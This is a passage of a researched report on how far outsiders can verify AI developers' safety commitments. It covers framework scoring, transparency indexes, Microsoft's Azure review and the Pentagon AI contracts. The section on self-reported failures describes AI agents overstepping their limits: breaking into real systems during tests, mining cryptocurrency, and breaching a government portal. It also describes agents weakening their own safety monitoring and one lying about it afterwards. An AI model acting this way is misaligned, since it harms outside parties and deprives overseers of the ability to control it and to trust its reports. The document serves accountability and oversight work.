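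The institute says the experts explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, so the Index offers no real comparison with OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, which also have defence work. Readers also cannot tell how much the Minab reports lowered Anthropic's grade, because the experts used no fixed weights. The panel saw announcements, policies and news stories, which can establish that a company sells to armed forces and what limits it has stated, but not whether a customer stayed within those limits.

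### Are the promises clear enough to score?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what companies' safety frameworks commit them to. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

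Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and the researchers accept that a young industry may fall short of it. But they also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to a lack of known methods.

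Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments in these documents make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them, and most leave major steps, such as pausing development, to the company's discretion. It is often unclear who has the final say. If a company promises to consider pausing and then carries on, an outsider cannot show that it failed to consider a pause.

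Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause training, so it may not apply to the version that replaced it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, as the paper discloses. The study does not independently confirm the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks. Their results still differ in places. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which covers only the text of the frameworks, but has a lower grade in the Index.

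Companies seem to be disclosing less overall. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the data used to train a model to its effects after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators and made several others stricter. They also assessed some companies for the first time. But AI21 Labs, one of the better performers, did stop disclosing the computing power and energy used in training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

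OpenAI's rank depended heavily on what was scored. It came first on the White House commitments, but second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has covered in all three editions. IBM showed the opposite pattern, with only about half of the points on the White House commitments. Both of OpenAI's results may be accurate, because it had published a good deal about testing its models for dangerous abilities, which the White House commitments emphasised, and much less about what went into the models.

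The transparency index also found that companies disclose especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has. An outsider would need this kind of information to check a company's claim about limits on use.

### Failures that companies reported themselves

Companies also publish evidence against themselves, which is the best argument for giving self-reporting some credit. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that, beyond this mistake, the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued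 their tasks recklessly. An outsider might have detected the break-ins, but could hardly have learned what the models had been told or how they had reasoned about it.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. On 20 October, the company described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI suggested that this could be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish that if it had only wanted to reassure its customers.

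The practice is not limited to American companies. The AI Safety Index describes a paper in which Alibaba researchers reported that an agent in training had, without being told to, probed internal networks and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall, rather than the research team, detected the activity. The Index's experts credited Alibaba with handling the problem properly.

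These reports are believable because companies gain little by inventing failures. They also help other developers, who can check whether their own tests have the same weakness. Disclosure can also lead to an outside inquiry. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a brief independent investigation that the evaluation group METR published in August about the Hugging Face break-in.

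However, self-reporting lets the company decide what to report and when. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to a November article in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

So for about three months, the government responsible for the portal could not look for damage or decide whether to warn anyone. Either OpenAI knew about the breach in June and was far too slow to tell that government, or its monitoring missed an agent breaking into a government system. Both possibilities count against relying on companies' assurances about themselves, and in the second case no disclosure policy would have helped until someone noticed the breach.

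In other cases, the public first heard about the problem from the victim, as with the Hugging Face break-in, or from outside researchers. The AI Safety Index reports that security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour of the researchers' warning but never replied to them.

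Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents go unreported, so a count of published cases is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI's 19 cases might mean that its agents misbehave more than its competitors' agents do, that it looks harder, or that it is more willing to publish. A ranking that penalized companies for each incident they disclosed would encourage them to disclose fewer. Scoring how quickly a company told the people affected and whether it explained the cause would be more useful, but measuring the speed requires a reliable date for when the company first knew.

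Some reporting may also be moving out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviews 13 organisations and finds uneven progress in how they document their models' effects. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Governments may be able to act on confidential incident reports, but researchers who score public documents won't see them.

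### What public documents can prove

Outsiders can use public documents to check whether a company kept a promise to publish something. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

They can also show that a company has removed a promise, as long as someone keeps the old versions. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. One of its cases is a commitment to delete model weights, which Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a class, but the announcement did not mention this one.

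Most of the promises that matter for safety are about conduct, however, and scores for these promises can be wrong in both directions. A company with strict security and few publications will look worse than it is, while one that publishes an impressive policy and ignores it will look better. Stelling and colleagues write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) scored disclosures in a narrower area, covering what three developers disclose about monitoring the reasoning that their models write out before answering. It similarly recommends that evaluators repeat the exercise with deeper access, either from inside the companies or as part of an independent verification organisation.

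The incident reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI admit failures are unusually good evidence of conduct, because they describe what the companies' systems did and publishing them was against the companies' interests. They can prove that a safeguard failed on a particular occasion, but not that it worked the rest of the time, which is what a customer or regulator mostly wants to know.

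## Can a supplier see what a military customer does with its product?

A company that supplies an armed force usually knows from its billing records what the force buys and how much, but it often knows little about what the force does with the product. For example, Microsoft reported in May 2025 that it had found no sign of misuse by the Israeli defence ministry. In September, after a newspaper's reporting had shown it where to look, it cut off some of the ministry's services.

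### "No evidence to date"

Early in 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's AI and cloud computing service, Azure. Employees and outsiders asked whether the technology had helped to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) answered in May with an unsigned blog post. According to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, the post appears to have been the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

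Microsoft wrote that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an unnamed outside firm to find out more. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and none that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

Later in the post, Microsoft said that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on government clouds run by other companies. It added that armed forces typically use their own software, or a defence contractor's, for surveillance and operations. Microsoft was candid about these limits, but they meant that the review could cover only the part of the ministry's computing that had left traces in Microsoft's own offices. Microsoft still ended the post by saying that it believed it had kept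 its human rights commitments.

A clean result from a review that misses most misuse offers little reassurance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 30 of 100 military customers are misusing a product, and that a review catches one misuser in five and never accuses an innocent customer. It will catch 6 misusers and clear the other 94 customers, 24 of whom are misusing the product. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a customer is misusing the product only from 30% to about 26%.

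If the chance of misuse before a review is *p* and the review detects misuse with probability *d*, the chance of misuse after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With a detection rate of nine in ten instead of one in five, that chance would be about 4%. Readers therefore need some idea of the detection rate to interpret "no evidence found", and Microsoft's post gave little reason to think it was high.

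### What The Guardian found, and what Microsoft then found

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to The Guardian. It describes how Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic eavesdropping unit, moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it could keep almost everyone's.

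The documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told them that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said that the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

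Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It told The Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. It is less clear what individual employees knew. An intelligence source said nobody was supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli executives exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". One leaked document described daily contact between the company's engineers and the unit.

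On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. The review had found evidence for "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Israeli army's statement, after the article came out, that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

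The investigators reached this finding without opening a single one of the ministry's files.

| Where evidence might be | Did the investigators examine it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages | Yes | What the ministry bought, how much storage it used, and what Microsoft's staff wrote about the work |
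| The ministry's content on Azure | No, because Microsoft promises customers not to read it | What the files contained and whose calls they recorded |
| Microsoft software on the ministry's own machines | No, because Microsoft has no view of it | What the ministry did with that software |
| Clouds that other companies run for the ministry | No, for the same reason | Whether similar work was going on elsewhere |

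Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and admitted that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. That is true of the intelligence officers' accounts, but it doesn't fully explain why Microsoft found nothing in May. The evidence it cited in September came from its own business records, and some of the leaked Microsoft documents dated from 2023 or earlier. In May the company lacked a precise allegation. By August it knew which unit, service and country to ask about. The newspaper's sources had raised the detection rate, in the terms of the illustration, and the same kind of records that had yielded nothing in May now gave Microsoft enough to act on.

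### The final summary and its critics

Microsoft closed the matter on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and that Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The summary does not report how the ministry responded or state outright that it broke the terms.

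A supplier that cannot read a customer's files can still ask the customer to explain how it uses the product, and withdraw the service if the explanation isn't good enough. This depends on whether the supplier has grounds to ask and whether losing the service would matter to the customer.

The company announced five follow-up steps:

1. It will strengthen the checks it makes before signing national security contracts.
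2. It will review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
3. It will periodically review its acceptable-use and national security policies, and how they apply when a project or the political situation changes.
4. It will give employees more guidance on those policies and on when to raise a question with someone more senior.
5. It will give employees more ways to report concerns, including an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review.

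These steps improve what Microsoft learns before a sale and what it hears from its own staff, but they don't let the company or anyone else see more of what a customer does afterward. The second and fifth may matter most, because employees with foreign security clearances may know things about a project that they are not free to tell headquarters.

Microsoft may have had that problem with its own Israeli subsidiary, not just with Unit 8200. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of the subsidiary left in May 2026, and several managers in its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft mentions none of these departures in its summary.

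No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group that had disrupted Microsoft's developer conference that week, called the investigation a sham, HG (2026) reported in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* for The Canary, a left-wing British site. "Sham" goes too far, since the review led Microsoft to cut off a military intelligence customer. It is harder to answer The Decoder's objection that the investigation did not establish what the ministry had stored on Azure or how it had used it, because nobody examined the data.

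Microsoft has also never revisited its claim of May 2025. Smith's message and the final summary both concern surveillance, and Microsoft does not address in either whether the recordings helped to plan airstrikes. Readers have only Microsoft's account of Covington's work, and cannot tell which of the five steps the law firm suggested. Microsoft also chose the firm, which raises a question about the firm's independence, as it does in most audits.

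### Customer privacy against verification

Microsoft responds to the main criticism by saying that reading a customer's content would violate the customer's privacy. This argument is serious because the company sells the same cloud to hospitals, banks and newspapers, and a promise not to read their files would give them little protection if a press report were enough to suspend it. A government that wanted a rival's or a journalist's secrets could make an allegation and ask the supplier to inspect the files. In this case, listening to the recordings would also have intruded again on the Palestinians whose calls the army had stored.

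Still, Microsoft was protecting the ministry's privacy. The people on the recordings had no contract with Microsoft, and nobody asked them whether they would accept an inspection, though many might have preferred one.

Smith set out two principles for the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. But a company that does not access customers' content cannot be sure that they aren't using its technology for mass surveillance. It can honestly promise only that it does not *knowingly* help with such surveillance, a much weaker promise.

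A supplier can learn more about a customer's use of its product without reading everything. It may be able to infer from storage bills and a list of the AI services used that the customer is building a large archive of speech and translating it, though not whose speech it is. A contract could also let an inspector with a security clearance examine a sample of the content if certain warning signs appeared. An ordinary business would have good reason to refuse such a clause, but a government that wants a company's help with intelligence work has a weaker claim to privacy because it is asking the company to take part in something that can lead to people's deaths. Still, few armies would let a foreign company's inspector see their intelligence files, and some could buy from another supplier.

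The ministry seems to have done that. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the recordings appeared to have left the country after its investigation was published, and that Unit 8200 planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's summary also mentions public reports of a planned transfer to a competitor. It has not been established whether the data arrived there. If it did, the surveillance continued after Microsoft stopped taking part in it.

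A military customer's use of a product may also have become harder to investigate. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel for a government programme called Nimbus, to keep government and security data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. A 2022 legal opinion from the Israeli justice ministry, quoted by +972 Magazine, warned that human rights laws in Europe might lead to orders restricting the cloud services Israel bought there.

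### Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon

Microsoft ran the machines that held the ministry's data, so it could examine the bills and switch off services. Anthropic has had much less information at the Pentagon, where it supplies the user through another company.

Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a data analysis company that announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Maven as a Palantir platform that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. The platform grew out of the project that Google left in 2018, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. An officer can pick out a possible target on the map, compare the aircraft or missiles available, and order a strike. A layer of Palantir software connects the platform to a language model, so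 far Claude, so that officers can ask questions about the data in ordinary English and request possible courses of action.

Even if Anthropic could read every request, it would see text that Palantir's software had put together, which might contain no sign of the operation it was used for.

In fact Anthropic cannot read the requests at all. When it said so to an appeals court in April, that was only one side's argument. Better evidence came on 27 August, when a court in a parallel case ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the following facts as undisputed:

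- Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.
- The version of Claude for national security customers includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.
- The usage policy for Pentagon work is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

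These facts come from Anthropic's own witnesses, and nobody independent inspected the systems for the court. But the government had argued that Anthropic might have a back door into its models, which gave it a strong motive to contradict the witnesses. It was also well placed to do so, but it backed away from the argument.

Anthropic has safeguards that detect harmful activity by commercial customers as it happens and can sometimes intervene. It knows less about what a military customer does, even though that customer's mistakes could do the most damage. Secrecy is one reason, but the Pentagon also argued that a supplier with access could sabotage a model in the middle of a war. An armed force might therefore see any access that lets a supplier check its red lines as a security risk. OpenAI claims it kept enough access to verify that the Pentagon observes its limits, but whether it can do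 so depends on the terms of its contract.

A supplier could try asking the integrator. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic asked Palantir whether the US military had used its AI in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro (Fortune, 2026). In a later story, Michael also alleged that Palantir had passed the question on to the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disputes this, saying it has not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with any partner, apart from routine technical matters.

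The court's order describes what appears to be the same exchange and notes that the record does not explain what concerned the Anthropic executive. It contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Michael nevertheless cited the questioning in the memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The court found the designation unlawful, but another supplier might still hesitate to ask how the military uses its product.

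### Claude and the war in Iran

The hardest case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US officials have said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It is also well documented that Maven's language features ran on Claude.

Information about Claude's own contribution comes from press reports. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* quotes a March Washington Post report that the military had used Maven to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of the Post's account, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One (2026) cautioned against attributing all of this to Claude, which is one part of a larger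 system. Maven's computer-vision models, for example, find objects in satellite and drone images without Claude.

The strike on the primary school in Minab came on the first day of the war. Amnesty International counted at least 120 children among more than 150 dead, and other counts are higher. US officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. But the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings.

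Reports about the cause differ. The people who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the analysts who build target lists before a war. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share information. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. All three accounts could be true, since software working from an outdated list can recommend a school. None establishes what Claude did, and the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

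In a Bloomberg interview quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the models were used.

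That is mostly right, although Amodei said "I think" and may have been reasoning from how Maven works. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a person chooses the target and orders the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision at Minab. But the usual procedure is weak evidence of what happened in one strike out of a thousand that day.

Proof that a person had approved the strike would not show how carefully they had considered it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that targeting could become so fast that human approval amounts to a "rubber stamp". Anthropic's red line rules out fully autonomous weapons, so a strike that an officer approved after a few seconds' glance would not cross it. Finding out whether anyone had properly considered the school would require records of what Maven displayed, who approved the target,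 and how long they had to decide.

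## Do the Pentagon contracts of 2026 make the companies' limits enforceable?

A contract can make a supplier's limits binding, but it protects people only if the wording clearly covers the use in question, someone can detect a breach, and the supplier can respond in time to prevent harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google negotiated with the Pentagon over such terms, and none has shown that it secured all three conditions. Anthropic asked for the clearest bans but could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. OpenAI says it can see how the Pentagon uses its models, but it accepted wording that ties its limits to laws the government interprets. Google reportedly gave up any veto over how the Pentagon uses its models.

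### The "any lawful use" memo

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a six-page memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the official in charge of purchasing to put standard "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July.

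Such a clause lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, so a supplier's own ban has force only where the law already forbids the same use. The supplier may still gain a contractual right to object to illegal uses.

Hegseth argued mainly for speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude before it goes into use. A 30-day target leaves them little time for that testing.

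The requirement may spread beyond the armed forces. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar clause. The clause would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

### What each company sought or accepted

Anthropic was already working with the Pentagon before the memo. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

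Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law could not meet its concern.

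Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered to let the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its bans. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, but Michael's objection is understandable, because an officer who needed an exception during an operation would have had to wait for the company's answer.

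On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal.

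Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed". On 2 March, after protests from users and from employees at OpenAI and Google, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences about surveillance. Google made its agreement in April. Less is known about its terms, and what is known comes from press reports.

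| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's agreement, as amended | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" | No veto for Google over lawful uses |
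| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No veto for Google over lawful uses |
| Technical safeguards | Anthropic cannot see requests or block them after deployment | OpenAI says it runs and updates them in a cloud-only deployment, with cleared staff "in the loop" | Google adjusts its filters when the government asks |

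OpenAI's contract clauses are narrower than the red lines it announced with them. Its red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to fire without a person's approval, the clause would not prevent OpenAI's model from directing it. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap, because it covers only decisions that require human approval under those same rules.

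The first of OpenAI's two answers is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, and this contract covers only the cloud. That is a good answer for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but a weaker one for a model in a data centre that picks targets and sends them to a weapon over a working link.

The company also answers that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for one policy, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons of 25 January 2023, but elsewhere refer only to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives". Other parts of the contract may specify the current versions of those rules too, but as Tillipman points out, the public cannot judge how this works without the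 full text.

### One request under each set of terms

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records that a data broker gathered from phone apps used by people living in the United States. The office asks a model to analyse them. The office's lawyers have concluded that buying data on the open market is not a "search", and that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, therefore does not require a warrant.

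The answer depends on what the office wants to find out. The table shows whether each set of terms would allow three versions of the request.

| What the office asks for | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, after 2 March | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movements of one named American citizen | Probably yes, because this is not "mass" surveillance | Yes, if lawful | No, unless "consistent with applicable laws" narrows the ban | Yes, if lawful |
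| The daily movements of everyone in an American city | No | Unclear | No, with the same proviso | Yes, if lawful |
| Everyone whom a suspected foreign agent met in that city | Unclear | Yes, if lawful | Probably yes, because the agent is the target | Yes, if lawful |

OpenAI's February text would have done little to stop any of these requests. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with a list of existing laws. The Pentagon could have argued that information anyone can buy is not private, or that a search limited to one city and one year is not unconstrained.

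The amendment of 2 March is much stronger. Consistent with applicable laws, its first sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the second, the Pentagon states its understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The word "mass" does not appear, so on paper OpenAI's amended contract protects an individual citizen whom Anthropic's ban would probably have left exposed.

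The extent of that protection depends partly on the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". The phrase may only add that the Pentagon must also obey the law, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. Under the second reading, the lawyers' conclusion about purchased data would make all three requests acceptable. Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure supports the second reading, because its limits refer to authorities that the Pentagon interprets and applies.

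Her argument addresses the first of the two new sentences, but the second supports OpenAI's reading. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, the Pentagon would have had little reason to single out purchased data, because surveillance using such data is the easiest to defend as legal. OpenAI's reading is probably the better one, but the Pentagon would be the first to apply the text and might interpret it differently without telling anyone.

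The word "intentionally" matters most for the request about the foreign agent. To find the people the agent met, the model has to search the records of everyone who was nearby, and its answer may include hundreds of Americans in the same station or café. The office could truthfully say that it had not set out to monitor them. Tillipman argues that the word "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or sets rules for handling them. Anthropic had raised a similar concern in its own negotiations, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

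The amendment also leaves out some of the people who appear in the data. In American intelligence law, "U.S. persons" are mainly citizens and permanent residents, so the term would not normally cover a foreign student or someone on a temporary work visa. Anthropic's term, "Americans", also leaves it unclear whether they are covered.

Which office makes the request may also matter. OpenAI writes that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. That would exclude some of the most likely customers for location data. But the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include this assurance, so readers cannot tell whether it is binding. It is also unclear whether the assurance covers intelligence officers who work for an ordinary military command.

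The wording of any limit matters less under Google's reported terms, because Google cannot veto a use that the government considers lawful, even if the agreement expresses an intention to avoid domestic surveillance. If one of Google's filters blocked such a use, the government could ask for the filter to be adjusted, and Google would reportedly have to help.

### What OpenAI's claim to verify compliance rests on

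OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards matter more than the wording. It says other developers have "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. In its own Q&A, OpenAI answers "No" when asked whether the Pentagon could use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and says it is "confident that this cannot happen".

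OpenAI says it can "independently verify" compliance because it runs the safety stack itself in the cloud and has cleared staff, including engineers who work alongside the government. If this works as described, OpenAI has much better evidence about its military customer than Anthropic ever had.

OpenAI has published a description of this arrangement and several contract clauses. In its post, OpenAI does not explain what the classifiers look for, how often they miss a breach, or how long it keeps records of requests. It also doesn't say how many cleared staff there are or what they may do if they find something wrong. OpenAI cites no outside confirmation that it can detect breaches and mentions no plan to seek any.

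The location request might reach the model as columns of coordinates, times and device numbers. A classifier could easily recognise that the coordinates are in Ohio, but it could not determine from them whether the office is tracking a citizen or a foreign agent, which is the deciding question under the March amendment. A cleared researcher could ask the office about its purpose, so the protection depends heavily on whether OpenAI's staff see individual requests and can insist on an answer.

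In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". The memo is weak evidence, because he was writing to his staff about a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut off his own company. OpenAI could answer him by letting an inspector with the necessary clearance test the classifiers and publish a short finding on how many planted breaches they caught.

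### What a supplier can do about a breach

Tillipman's main argument is that contract law would usually help too late, even if a supplier such as OpenAI detected a breach. When the government acts, it is "the first and often only interpreter" of what the terms allow. A supplier that disagrees can start a dispute, but resolving it may take months or years, and by then the surveillance or the strike has already taken place.

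The remedy depends on the type of contract, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which generally requires a supplier in a dispute to keep working and claim compensation afterwards, usually in money. The government can also change the work or end the contract for its own convenience, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

Many AI deals seem to use Other Transaction agreements, which are more flexible than standard contracts. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was one. The standard rules on disputes do not apply to these agreements, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. This could favour a company that bargained well, for example by winning the right to suspend service during a dispute. OpenAI has not published such a clause. Where an integrator such as Palantir sits between the developer and the government, the important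 terms may be in a separate commercial contract that neither the developer nor the government fully controls.

When asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI replied that it could terminate the contract, "as with any contract", and that it did not expect this to happen. Tillipman argues that termination is a weak remedy, because it cannot undo the use that prompted it and because a company will hesitate to withdraw the whole service, including uses it has no objection to, over one disputed request.

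The government may not let a company withdraw its model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude, and that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes that believable, as does his 27 February order, which cut Anthropic off but said the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

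A supplier's threat to leave is hard to use as leverage. The threat is serious only if the Pentagon can't easily replace the model, and in that case the government has a strong reason to stop the supplier from leaving. A company can still end its own part in conduct it objects to by withdrawing, as Microsoft did when it cut off services to an Israeli military unit, but the conduct may continue with another supplier.

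### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

Technical safeguards avoid the problem of delay because a filter can stop a request before the model answers it. Tillipman accepts that this may make OpenAI's safety stack its most meaningful protection. However, the contract allows use for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says that it keeps "full discretion" over the stack. Tillipman points out that the published terms do not settle which prevails if the stack blocks a lawful request.

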